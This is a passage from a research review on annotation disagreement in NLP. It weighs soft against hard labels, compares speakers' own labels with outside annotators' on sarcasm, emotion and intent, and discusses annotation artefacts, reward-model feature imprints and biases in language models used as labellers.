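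Training on soft labels gave a slightly lower F1 than training on hard labels in Ohman and Koufakou (2026), *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, but the hard labels weren't majority labels. Three annotators marked the emotions in 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and could choose several for each sentence. The hard labels included every emotion that any annotator chose. For "He was gone and the old man felt nothing," two people chose sadness and one chose surprise, so the hard label included both. The study therefore compares soft labels with a different way of keeping minority answers. F1 was 0.616 with hard labels, 0.589 with soft labels, and 0.607 with soft labels that also took account of how intense the annotators thought each emotion was. The study reports only one training run for each model, so these small differences may be due to chance.

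### Do they bring the model closer to the annotators?

In the same emotion study, soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' vote shares. The loss against those shares fell from 0.681 with hard labels to 0.577 with soft labels, and to 0.548 when the soft labels included intensity. The theory predicts this, because the soft-label models trained on almost exactly what the test measured.

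The Arabic study shows that such an average can hide a trade-off. Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. A model can produce this pattern just by becoming less certain about everything. Suppose it lowers its probability of sexism from 0.9 to 0.8 on every comment. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, the Manhattan distance falls from 0.47 to 0.27. If all three did, the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The gain on the first comment equals the loss on the second, and the model has learned nothing about what makes a comment contested.

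Soft labels don't always help even on average. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained several models on GoEmotions, and the three standard ones ended up slightly further from the annotators' split with soft labels (a difference of 0.528 to 0.538) than with majority labels (0.516 to 0.524). The soft-label models seem to have spread their probabilities too widely, since making the probabilities more extreme after training reduced the difference to 0.470–0.482. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model, which may have limited how well the models could learn the splits. Most comments also had only three to five annotators.

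Inoshita and Ueno also found that bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy can move its probabilities further from the annotators' split. They adjusted the probabilities of another model, one of their own design, to fit the majority labels. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.193 to 0.079, but its difference from the annotators' split rose from 0.490 to 0.528. A developer who reports only one of these measures could miss that the other got worse.

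### Can the model tell which items are contested?

A moderation team might want a model to send contested comments to a person, which requires the model to be less certain about contested comments than about unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model would rank a random contested comment as more uncertain than a random unanimous one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 67%, while a simple model based on word counts scored about 59% to 60%.

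The models with one head per annotator flagged roughly the right number of comments as contested, but often flagged the wrong ones. The soft-label models sometimes scored better than a rule that flagged every comment, but only when they flagged far more comments than the annotators had disagreed about.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried prompting GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model. Asking it how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist brought its answers closer to their split than asking for a single verdict, and slightly improved F1. But on most of the test sets, its uncertainty was no better than word counts at identifying contested comments. Giving it eight of an annotator's past answers didn't consistently help it predict that person's labels. Its error rate was lower than with the single-verdict prompt on Saudi and Egyptian comments, but rose from 20.6% to 23.7%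 on Moroccan ones. So although past answers helped in LeWiDi-2025, putting a few in a prompt may not be enough.

### Which goals do soft labels serve?

Soft labels are most useful when the developer wants to predict how readers will split between interpretations. For example, a tool that checks the tone of emails could warn a writer that about 40% of readers would find a message curt, while a model trained on majority labels might predict with high confidence that it sounds fine. The developer should still check contested and unanimous items separately and be wary of percentages based on three or five votes.

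If a developer needs only the most common reading, the evidence gives little reason to expect soft labels to improve accuracy, though they usually do little harm. Soft labels are also not enough to identify the items that annotators disagree on. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that identifying these items may require a model trained specifically to predict disagreement.

Soft labels also can't correct annotators who misjudge what users want, because a model that learned the annotators' split perfectly would learn their bias too.

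## How far do annotators' interpretations depart from what the speaker meant?

To measure annotators' bias, researchers need first-party and third-party labels for the same kind of utterance. Few datasets have both. Those that do cover sarcasm, emotion, online comments and opinions of chatbot conversations, so they show how well outsiders interpret people in general, but not how often outsiders would misread the board request.

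### Sarcastic tweets

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had posted at least two days earlier. The users explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it without the sarcasm. A linguist discarded tweets with unclear explanations, which left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

The researchers then had three annotators label each tweet in the test set and took the majority label. They chose annotators of the same gender and country, to limit differences in what people count as sarcasm. Their published comparison covers 459 tweets:

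| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The majority label matched the author's on 383 tweets, or 83%. This is only slightly better than calling every tweet non-sarcastic, which would have matched 81% of the time because most of the tweets weren't sarcastic.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Authors called 19% of the tweets sarcastic and annotators called 24% sarcastic. If both had labeled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.19 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.76 = 66% of tweets. Kappa between authors and the annotators' majority is therefore about 0.51.

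Pairs of annotators agreed with each other even less, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the majority judgment of three people varies less than one person's judgment. But it suggests that some of the errors were mistakes by individual annotators, which a larger panel could outvote.

### What a perfect copy of the annotators would score

A model that copied the majority labels perfectly would find 61 of the 87 tweets that their authors meant sarcastically, a recall of 70%. Of the 111 tweets it flagged as sarcastic, 61 would be, a precision of 55%. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), would be 0.62. If the developer tested the same model against the annotators' labels, as is usual, its F1 would be a perfect 1, and the errors would go unnoticed.

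These figures are rough because there are so few tweets. The 95% interval is about 60% to 79% for recall and 46% to 64% for precision.

Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where sarcasm is rarer than in this dataset. Suppose 10% of utterances are sarcastic, and annotators still catch 70% of these and wrongly flag 13% of the rest. Out of 1,000 utterances, they would flag 70 sarcastic ones and about 120 others, so only about 37% of the utterances they flagged would be sarcastic.

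In 2019, the best of the seven models that Oprea and Magdy tested had an F1 of 0.36, far below the limit set by the annotators' score. But that limit applies only to a model that copies the annotators. Studies of emotion suggest that text often contains clues that annotators overlook, and a model that used those clues could do better.

### Emotions in social-media posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected 729 posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked every emotion they thought each of their own posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six annotators then judged each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

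The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote and compared the results with the authors' labels. The scores below are macro averages, so each emotion counts equally, however rare it is.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

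The language models found far more of the authors' emotions than people did, but they were no more precise than the similar annotators. Adding the author's age, gender and race to the prompt changed F1 by a statistically significant but very small amount.

For at least half of the posts, the dissimilar annotators' majority labels did not overlap with the author's. Majority voting is part of the reason. If one annotator labels a post as joy, another as excitement and a third as amusement, no emotion gets two votes, so the group has no majority label even though all three noticed that the author was pleased. A long list of similar emotions therefore makes annotators look worse than they are at telling whether someone is happy or upset.

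*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) used posts from Vent, a social network, that their writers had labeled with 88 different emotions. On 2,640 test posts, a model trained on the writers' labels predicted them with an F1 of 0.181, while human readers scored 0.151. Both scores are low, though guessing among 88 equally common emotions would score only about 0.01. The model outscored the readers by 19.9% on specific emotions but by only 3.1% on broad categories. Part of its advantage may therefore come from learning how Vent's users choose between similar labels, rather than from identifying their feelings more accurately.

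### Feelings that people don't express

People don't always mean to convey the emotions they feel. A customer who is afraid of losing money may leave that fear out of a polite message to the company. A reader who misses the fear hasn't necessarily misunderstood the message. Comparing annotators' interpretations with what speakers say they felt can therefore show a larger gap than comparing them with what speakers say they meant.

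In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people chatted in Dutch with a student posing as a customer-service chatbot. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own messages from one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same 838 messages. The outsiders' agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.61 with one another but averaged 0.21 with the participants.

This looks more like a shared bias than like the individual slips in *iSarcasm*, so hiring more annotators would do little to correct it.

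Participants often reported fear, relief or admiration that outsiders didn't see. Outsiders saw far more desire and gratitude than participants reported, perhaps because they relied on phrases such as "I want" and "thank you". Some of this gap may exist because the two groups understood the labels differently. Two of the outsiders were trained annotators and the third was the study's main author, so they probably shared a view of what counts as "desire". Participants had no training and might not have thought of a refund request as expressing an emotion.

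In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict how speakers said they felt. They trained the models on podcast recordings that observers had rated on two scales, from calm to excited and from negative to positive. They tested them on MuSE, a set of 273 monologues whose speakers rated their own state immediately after talking. They used the concordance correlation to measure agreement, which is 1 only if two sets of ratings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

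| Comparison on MuSE | Calm to excited | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Observers with speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Audio model with observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Audio model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text model with observers | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Text model with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The audio model predicted how excited a speaker sounded to observers, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how excited the speaker felt. The text model, trained on the observers' ratings, scored 0.32 at predicting speakers' positive or negative feelings, close to the observers' own 0.35. It scored much higher against the observers' ratings, so testing it only on those would have overstated how well it predicted what speakers felt.

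The gap was smaller when people talked about things that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The same model's predictions of positive or negative feeling correlated with speakers' own ratings at 0.8 for level 5, 0.49 for level 4, and nearly 0 for levels 1 and 2. People may express feelings more openly about important subjects. Their feelings may also vary less from one unimportant subject to another, which would lower the correlation. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand.

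### Facts and opinions on Facebook

Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, surveyed 9,174 people who had started exchanges in the comments on public Facebook pages. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they had been trying to share a fact, share an opinion, look for information, look for opinions or make a joke. Another 7,129 people rated the purpose of a comment they had replied to.

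Repliers overestimated how often writers were giving opinions, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with the writers' own 3.4. They also overestimated how often writers were looking for information or opinions, but not how often writers were sharing facts. Too few people responded for the researchers to match writers with their own repliers, so these averages show a general bias but not how often a particular reader was wrong.

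Unlike paid annotators, the repliers had taken part in the conversations. Their bias suggests that taking part doesn't close the gap between a reader's interpretation and what the speaker meant, although an outsider might do worse.

### Does training on the speaker's own labels help?

Chang and colleagues trained one set of models on writers' ratings and another on repliers' ratings, then tested both on what writers said they had intended. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random comment with some purpose than to a random comment without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for models that saw only the comment:

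| What the writer intended | Trained on writers' ratings | Trained on repliers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Share a fact | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Look for information | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Share an opinion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Look for opinions | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Averaged across models, including those that also saw the reply, AUC was 3.4% lower with repliers' ratings than with readers' labels. The absolute drop was only about 0.025, so readers' labels were a fairly good substitute for repliers' ratings when ranking comments.

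But AUC can't detect the repliers' main bias. If a model raises its score for "sharing an opinion" by the same amount on every comment, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUC. A developer who used the model to estimate how many commenters meant to give an opinion could therefore get a number that is far too high.

*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) describes the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which supplied the sarcasm data for the LeWiDi-2025 competition. Volunteers imagined situations with an acquaintance called Steve and replied to him. In one, he gives them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants, and one volunteer replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." After answering every situation, the volunteers rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and then between four and six observers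 rated each reply. The volunteers called 31% of the replies sarcastic and the observers called 34% sarcastic, but they could still have disagreed about many individual replies.

Jang and Frassinelli trained three language models on each kind of label. They tested each model on replies with the same kind of label and on a separate set of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. The table gives F-scores for models that saw the situation as well as the reply.

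| Model | Authors' labels, same corpus | Observers' labels, same corpus | Trained on authors, tested on tweets | Trained on observers, tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Within the corpus, models predicted observers' labels better than authors' labels. Each model was tested on the kind of label it was trained on, so this shows only that observers' labels are easier to predict. Observers judge from the words and the situation, which the model is also given, while authors know things that neither the observers nor the model has access to.

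More surprisingly, models trained on observers' labels predicted tweet authors' intentions at least as well as models trained on authors' labels. A label based on several observers may be less noisy than one author's rating, which could make up for some bias. The advantage is tiny, though, and scores near 0.5 suggest that neither kind of training carried over well from imagined conversations to Twitter.

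First-party labels are therefore not always better training data. They were clearly but modestly better than readers' labels in the Facebook study, where the test comments resembled the training comments. They are more certain to help in testing, since only first-party labels can show that a model has learned its annotators' mistakes.

### Judging a conversation on the user's behalf

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) is about opinions of a conversation rather than the meaning of an utterance. People chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, then rated how much they liked the conversation and how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions and were told to judge as if they were the user.

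The outsiders' ratings matched the users' own ratings poorly. Their average rating of how much the user liked the conversation correlated with the user's rating at only 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for those about factual topics. The correlations for similarity of style were −0.28 and 0.01. One user, who was excited about moving house, rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

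These correlations are imprecise because each is based on about 50 conversations. The 95% intervals for liking are roughly −0.14 to 0.40 and 0.07 to 0.58. The outsiders also agreed little with each other, which would lower the correlations even if they had no shared bias. Still, telling people to imagine themselves as the user was not enough to reproduce users' opinions, which matters for chatbot developers who rely on annotators to judge as users would.

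### Why outsiders get it wrong

The simplest cause is missing context. One tweet in *iSarcasm* thanks someone for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. Nobody could tell from the tweet that the writer whose books were on sale had accused the person tweeting of lying about catching a flight to Singapore. In the emotion study, one person introduced a pet dove called Toki and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, but the words contained little evidence of those emotions. Many other posts that annotators misread came from Reddit discussions and appeared without the surrounding conversation.

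Social distance also seems to matter. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020), also by Oprea and Magdy, used tweets from British women and American men aged 25 to 34. It compared annotators who matched the author with annotators who differed in only one trait (age, gender, country or native language). Age, country and being a native English speaker significantly affected how well annotators recognised intended sarcasm. In the emotion study, matching annotators to authors also helped, but it only raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.32, so a developer can't expect demographic matching to close most of the gap.

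Annotators also may not share the author's conventions. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. Annotators from different countries disagreed more than annotators from the same country. On Facebook, writers who used phrases such as "in fact" were slightly more likely to say they had meant to share a fact, but people who replied weren't more likely to think that was the writer's intention.

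Some people add "#sarcasm" to a tweet, perhaps because they suspect that the sarcasm won't be clear without it. In one older dataset, the researchers removed these tags before showing the tweets to annotators. Oprea and Magdy found that the annotators had labelled 58% of the tagged tweets as not sarcastic. A tag doesn't always signal sarcasm, since someone can write "#sarcasm annoys me!" and mean it, but most of these mismatches probably reflect a real difference between what the writer meant and what the annotators understood.

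If authors have sarcastic habits, their earlier posts might help show what they mean. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) trained models that used only an author's past tweets, not the tweet being classified. The best model had an F1 of 0.55 when predicting annotators' labels in the older dataset, but 0.83 when predicting which of the same tweets had a sarcasm tag. The researchers conclude that authors' history predicts whether they intend sarcasm but not whether others perceive it. That fits the theory, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because switching to tags raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%, and a high F1 is easier to get when the category is common.

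### Can authors be trusted?

All these comparisons treat the speaker's label as correct, but speakers can misremember, misreport or misunderstand the question. *iSarcasm* kept only 777 of the 1,236 tweets that people submitted as sarcastic. Some failed technical checks, and a linguist rejected others that came with nonsensical explanations, probably written by people who were filling in the survey just to get paid.

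Authors didn't have to explain the tweets they called non-sarcastic, so those labels were checked less strictly, and mistakes in them could make annotators look worse than they were. Suppose 19 of the 372 such tweets in the comparison, about 5%, were really sarcastic, and annotators recognised all of them. The annotators' precision would rise from 55% to 72%, and their recall from 70% to 75%. A few careless authors could therefore account for a good part of the apparent error, though not for the 26 sarcastic tweets that annotators missed.

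The emotion study had similar problems. Many authors marked their own posts as neutral although the posts contained clear signs of emotion. The researchers suspected that some of these labels were false but kept them, since nobody can check what an author felt.

Forgetting seems less of a problem for recent utterances. The Facebook survey took place within about two months of the comments, and the answers had almost no correlation with how long people had waited to respond, though this doesn't prove that their memories were accurate. Twitter users, by contrast, could submit much older tweets, and the oldest in *iSarcasm* dates from 2008.

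People looking back at their own behaviour may also start to judge it as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues compared MuSE with IEMOCAP, a dataset in which actors watched recordings of their performances before rating their emotions. The actors' agreement with observers was 0.56 for excitement and 0.78 for positive or negative feeling, far higher than in MuSE. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay in rating is probably the reason, though actors also try to make emotions visible, which could contribute. If delay does have this effect, a first-party label is most informative when the developer collects it soon after the utterance, before the speaker has to reconstruct what they meant.

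Higher agreement isn't a good reason to prefer third-party labels. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites earlier research in which annotators agreed more when they labelled emotions from the reader's perspective. We would expect this if readers know their own reactions better than they know the writer's feelings. A developer who chose the labelling task with the highest agreement would then measure readers' reactions, whether or not the product needed them.

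### Which label suits which use?

Oprea and Magdy recommend using authors' intentions for opinion mining, which companies use to learn what people think of their products. If a customer praises a phone sarcastically, the company needs to know that the customer dislikes it, even if most readers would miss the sarcasm. El-Tawil and colleagues make a similar argument about mental health, where a patient's own report of distress matters more than whether the patient sounds distressed.

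For hate-speech detection, Oprea and Magdy recommend using audiences' perceptions of a post, because a post can hurt people whatever its author meant. Chang and colleagues had annotators read comments from ordinary arguments, each meant to share either a fact or an opinion, but not both. Among the comments meant as facts, those that annotators took for opinions were followed by more uncivil conversations (median incivility score 0.09) than those they recognised as facts (0.07). The difference is small and doesn't prove that the misunderstanding caused the incivility, since some comments may have been both harder to interpret and more provocative. But a moderator trying to predict which conversations will turn uncivil would have reason to consider readers' interpretations as well as writers' intentions.

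Some tools need labels from both the writer and readers. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) proposes a system that would warn people when readers may misjudge the emotion in a post. It builds on WRIME, a Japanese dataset in which the writer and three readers rated the strength of eight emotions in each post. Readers tended to underestimate writers' emotions, especially anger and trust. A model trained only on readers' ratings could predict that a post will seem mildly annoyed, but it couldn't warn that the writer is angrier than readers will think.

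## What do models learn from annotators besides the meaning?

A model can predict annotators' labels without interpreting the text. Suppose annotators label a thousand requests like the board request, and the tired ones pick the first option on the form, "directors' summary", whenever a request is long. A model could then get many labels right by counting words, without working out what "for the board" refers to. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so it is the same whether the model reached that probability by counting words or by interpreting the request. Researchers call a clue like length an annotation artefact if its link to the label comes from how people produced the data and not from the task.

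### Guessing the label without the premise

A simple test for artefacts in an NLI dataset is to give a program only the hypotheses. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so the program should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only a sentence's words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

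The clues came from shortcuts people took when writing hypotheses to fit each label. For a true hypothesis, many replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. For one that might be true, they added a detail or a motive, with words such as "sad", "favorite" or "because". For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the photograph were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that "sleeping" appeared 1,747 times in a third of SNLI's training data, and that 84% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions.

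These artefacts don't make the individual labels wrong. If a caption says that a man is running, "The man is sleeping" does contradict it. SNLI's labels are close to first-party labels, since the writers knew which label they were writing for. Getting labels from the person who produced the text therefore doesn't prevent artefacts.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models of the time, which were given both sentences. The best model correctly labelled 93% of the SNLI pairs that fastText had got right, but only 73% of those it had got wrong. The models had learned more than word clues, since 73% is far above chance, but their overall scores overstated their ability at inference. Deleting the easy examples wouldn't necessarily help, because if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two labels.

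### Learning the writer and the instructions

A model can also learn the habits of particular annotators, because a few people often write most of a dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained the language model BERT to predict who wrote each question. It identified that writer with an F1 of 0.8. For the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, another set of questions, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91. Scores for MNLI's writers were lower, below 0.5.

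Adding the writer's ID to each item raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The researchers also tested BERT on five small groups of OpenBookQA writers whose questions were not in the training data. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. These figures are rough because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, but accuracy fell for all five groups. In the same test on MNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

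The new writers might have asked harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most prolific writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both sets of questions, which would be surprising if the questions were just difficult. The researchers recommend using different annotators for training and testing, which LeWiDi-2025 didn't do.

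Annotators pick up some habits from the developer's instructions. SNLI's instructions used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. "Animal" and "outdoors" later became clues to entailment. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such copying in 14 datasets, mostly of questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items that annotators wrote. In one dataset, all the example questions about the duration of events contained "How long", and so did 88% of the questions that people wrote for the test set. When the researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing annotators examples, the pattern was much less common.

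Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on items that had the pattern. They tested two sizes of the T5 model on six datasets. The smaller one scored about 16% lower on items without the pattern, and the larger one about 8% lower. They studied what annotators write, but instructions could also affect how annotators read. If the guidelines for labelling chatbot requests present the board request as asking for a directors' summary, annotators may interpret "for the team" and "for the client" the same way without thinking about what each user wanted.

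### Do larger models still use these clues?

These experiments used models that are small by current standards. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight much larger ones, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which leaves many pairs that people find difficult or impossible to label, and measured how much of each model's ability survived:

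R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

For example, the open model OLMo 3 32B had an accuracy of 89% on complete pairs and an R of 70, so it still labelled about 72% of pairs correctly without their nouns. The seven models that answered directly had an R of 36 to 70 on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a model. The R of Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, differed less between the two datasets, at 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI.

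The models might have remembered MNLI from their training data, so the researchers made 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Without nouns, all eight models retained more of their ability on the MNLI-style items (R of 50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested retained less on the MNLI-style items (42 to 59) than on the others (62 to 74). Memory can't explain either result, because none of the models had seen the items.

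Large models therefore still use word clues, but they don't depend on them. With every word in place, the eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the clue-free items correctly. A high score on MNLI doesn't show whether a model reached its answers by inference or from clues. But the new items are few, and most had only one human check. The clue-free hypotheses were also longer, which could explain some of the difference between the two styles.

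Language models also produce artefacts when they write the data, and these can be stronger than those of human annotators. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4 and two other models and had them write hypotheses. BERT could identify the right label from the hypothesis alone for 86% to 96% of these, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming" more than 16,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses with that word were contradictions. The models also seemed to copy from the instructions. "Someone" and "catch" appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, and both words became clues to the neutral label in Llama 2's hypotheses.

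### What reward models learn from preference data

Preference data has no hypothesis to test separately, but researchers can ask which features of a response raise its score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small open reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. The researchers then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

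r = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Here r is the score, α is a baseline for the pair, and each x is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers call β the feature imprint. It estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was 2.09, on scores that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Under the usual formula for reward models, a lead of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% chance that an annotator prefers the harmless response. Eloquence, which the developers had not intended to reward, had an imprint of 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the eloquent response. But an earlier version of the model, trained only on other datasets, had imprints of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. The reward for eloquence therefore predates training on Anthropic's data, which seems to have reduced it.

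In 26% of all the pairs, the trained model gave a higher score to the response that the annotator had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. Their abstract seems to tie the figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the annotator, but it covers the whole dataset. Such disagreement was just more common among the resistant pairs, as a comparison of the model before and after training on Anthropic's data shows:

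| Did the reward model match the annotator's choice? | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |

The agreement rates leave out the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated neither response as more helpful or harmless. When the researchers read the pairs themselves, they also found the responses in many of them hard to tell apart. The reward model gave such responses similar scores, so a small change could reverse their order. Mismatches were also more likely when the rejected response had good features or the chosen one had bad features. Revel and colleagues conclude that unclear pairs cause part of the resistance.

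"Ambiguous" here describes a pair of responses that are hard to rank. An ambiguous request can produce such a pair. For example, response A might summarise the report for the directors, while response B condenses the board's own report, and both may look equally helpful and harmless. The annotator's choice then depends on how they read the request, which isn't captured by any feature, so the reward model can't predict it.

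The 26% is not an error rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators agreed on only 59% of prompts from the same source, counting "no preference" as an answer. A reward model that matched every recorded choice would therefore have learned many choices that another person would not have made. The feature labels are also uncertain, because some changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Language models as annotators

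Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to label text in place of people. The models are fast and cheap, and in the study of social-media posts they identified authors' emotions better than human outsiders did. Reproducing how people split over the meaning of an ambiguous sentence is a more demanding test. *Lost in Inference* found that larger models' probabilities came closer to the human votes in ChaosNLI, but were still much further from those votes than two groups of people are from each other.

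The study also examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found that all of them were open to interpretation. In one pair, a speaker says that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. The other 69 chose contradiction, which MNLI counts as correct.

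In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to use four people's explanations to predict how 100 people's labels would split. They used 341 MNLI pairs that appear in both ChaosNLI and VariErr NLI. They gave two language models, Mixtral and Llama 3, each pair with one annotator's explanation at a time, then averaged the resulting probabilities. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the 100 people's split.

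| Source of the prediction | Distance |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three labels | 0.307 |
| The four annotators' own labels | 0.282 |
| Mixtral, without explanations | 0.292 |
| Mixtral, with explanations | 0.255 |
| Mixtral, with explanations and labels | 0.208 |
| Llama 3, without explanations | 0.245 |
| Llama 3, with explanations | 0.245 |
| Llama 3, with explanations and labels | 0.237 |

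The explanations helped Mixtral much more than Llama 3. Adding the labels helped partly because the models sometimes misread the explanations. When an annotator explained a neutral label by writing that the premise didn't mention something, a model could take this as a reason for contradiction. Some of Mixtral's gain may also come from smoothing. With only four votes, a label often gets none. Moving a little probability to that label would bring the prediction closer to a split among 100 people, even if the model didn't understand the explanations.

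A distance of 0.208 is still about three times the 0.07 that separated two groups of 100 people on other MNLI pairs. A small distance also doesn't guarantee good training data. Chen and colleagues trained smaller models on the predicted splits and found that predictions about equally far from the human split could produce quite different models.

### How one bias can change a finding

A labeller can be right about most texts and still mislead researchers if its mistakes follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd annotators on 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that most annotators considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or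 more. A single annotator, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups.

This matters because people address each other more often in replies than at the start of a thread. Suppose every comment is non-toxic, and 10% of opening comments but 40% of late replies contain four or more uses of "you", while the rest contain none. Haiku would flag about 16% of the opening comments (0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 51%) and about 28% of the late replies. A researcher would conclude that conversations become more toxic as they go on, although only the use of "you" had increased.

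Something similar happened with the real comments. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the annotators' labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the problem worse.

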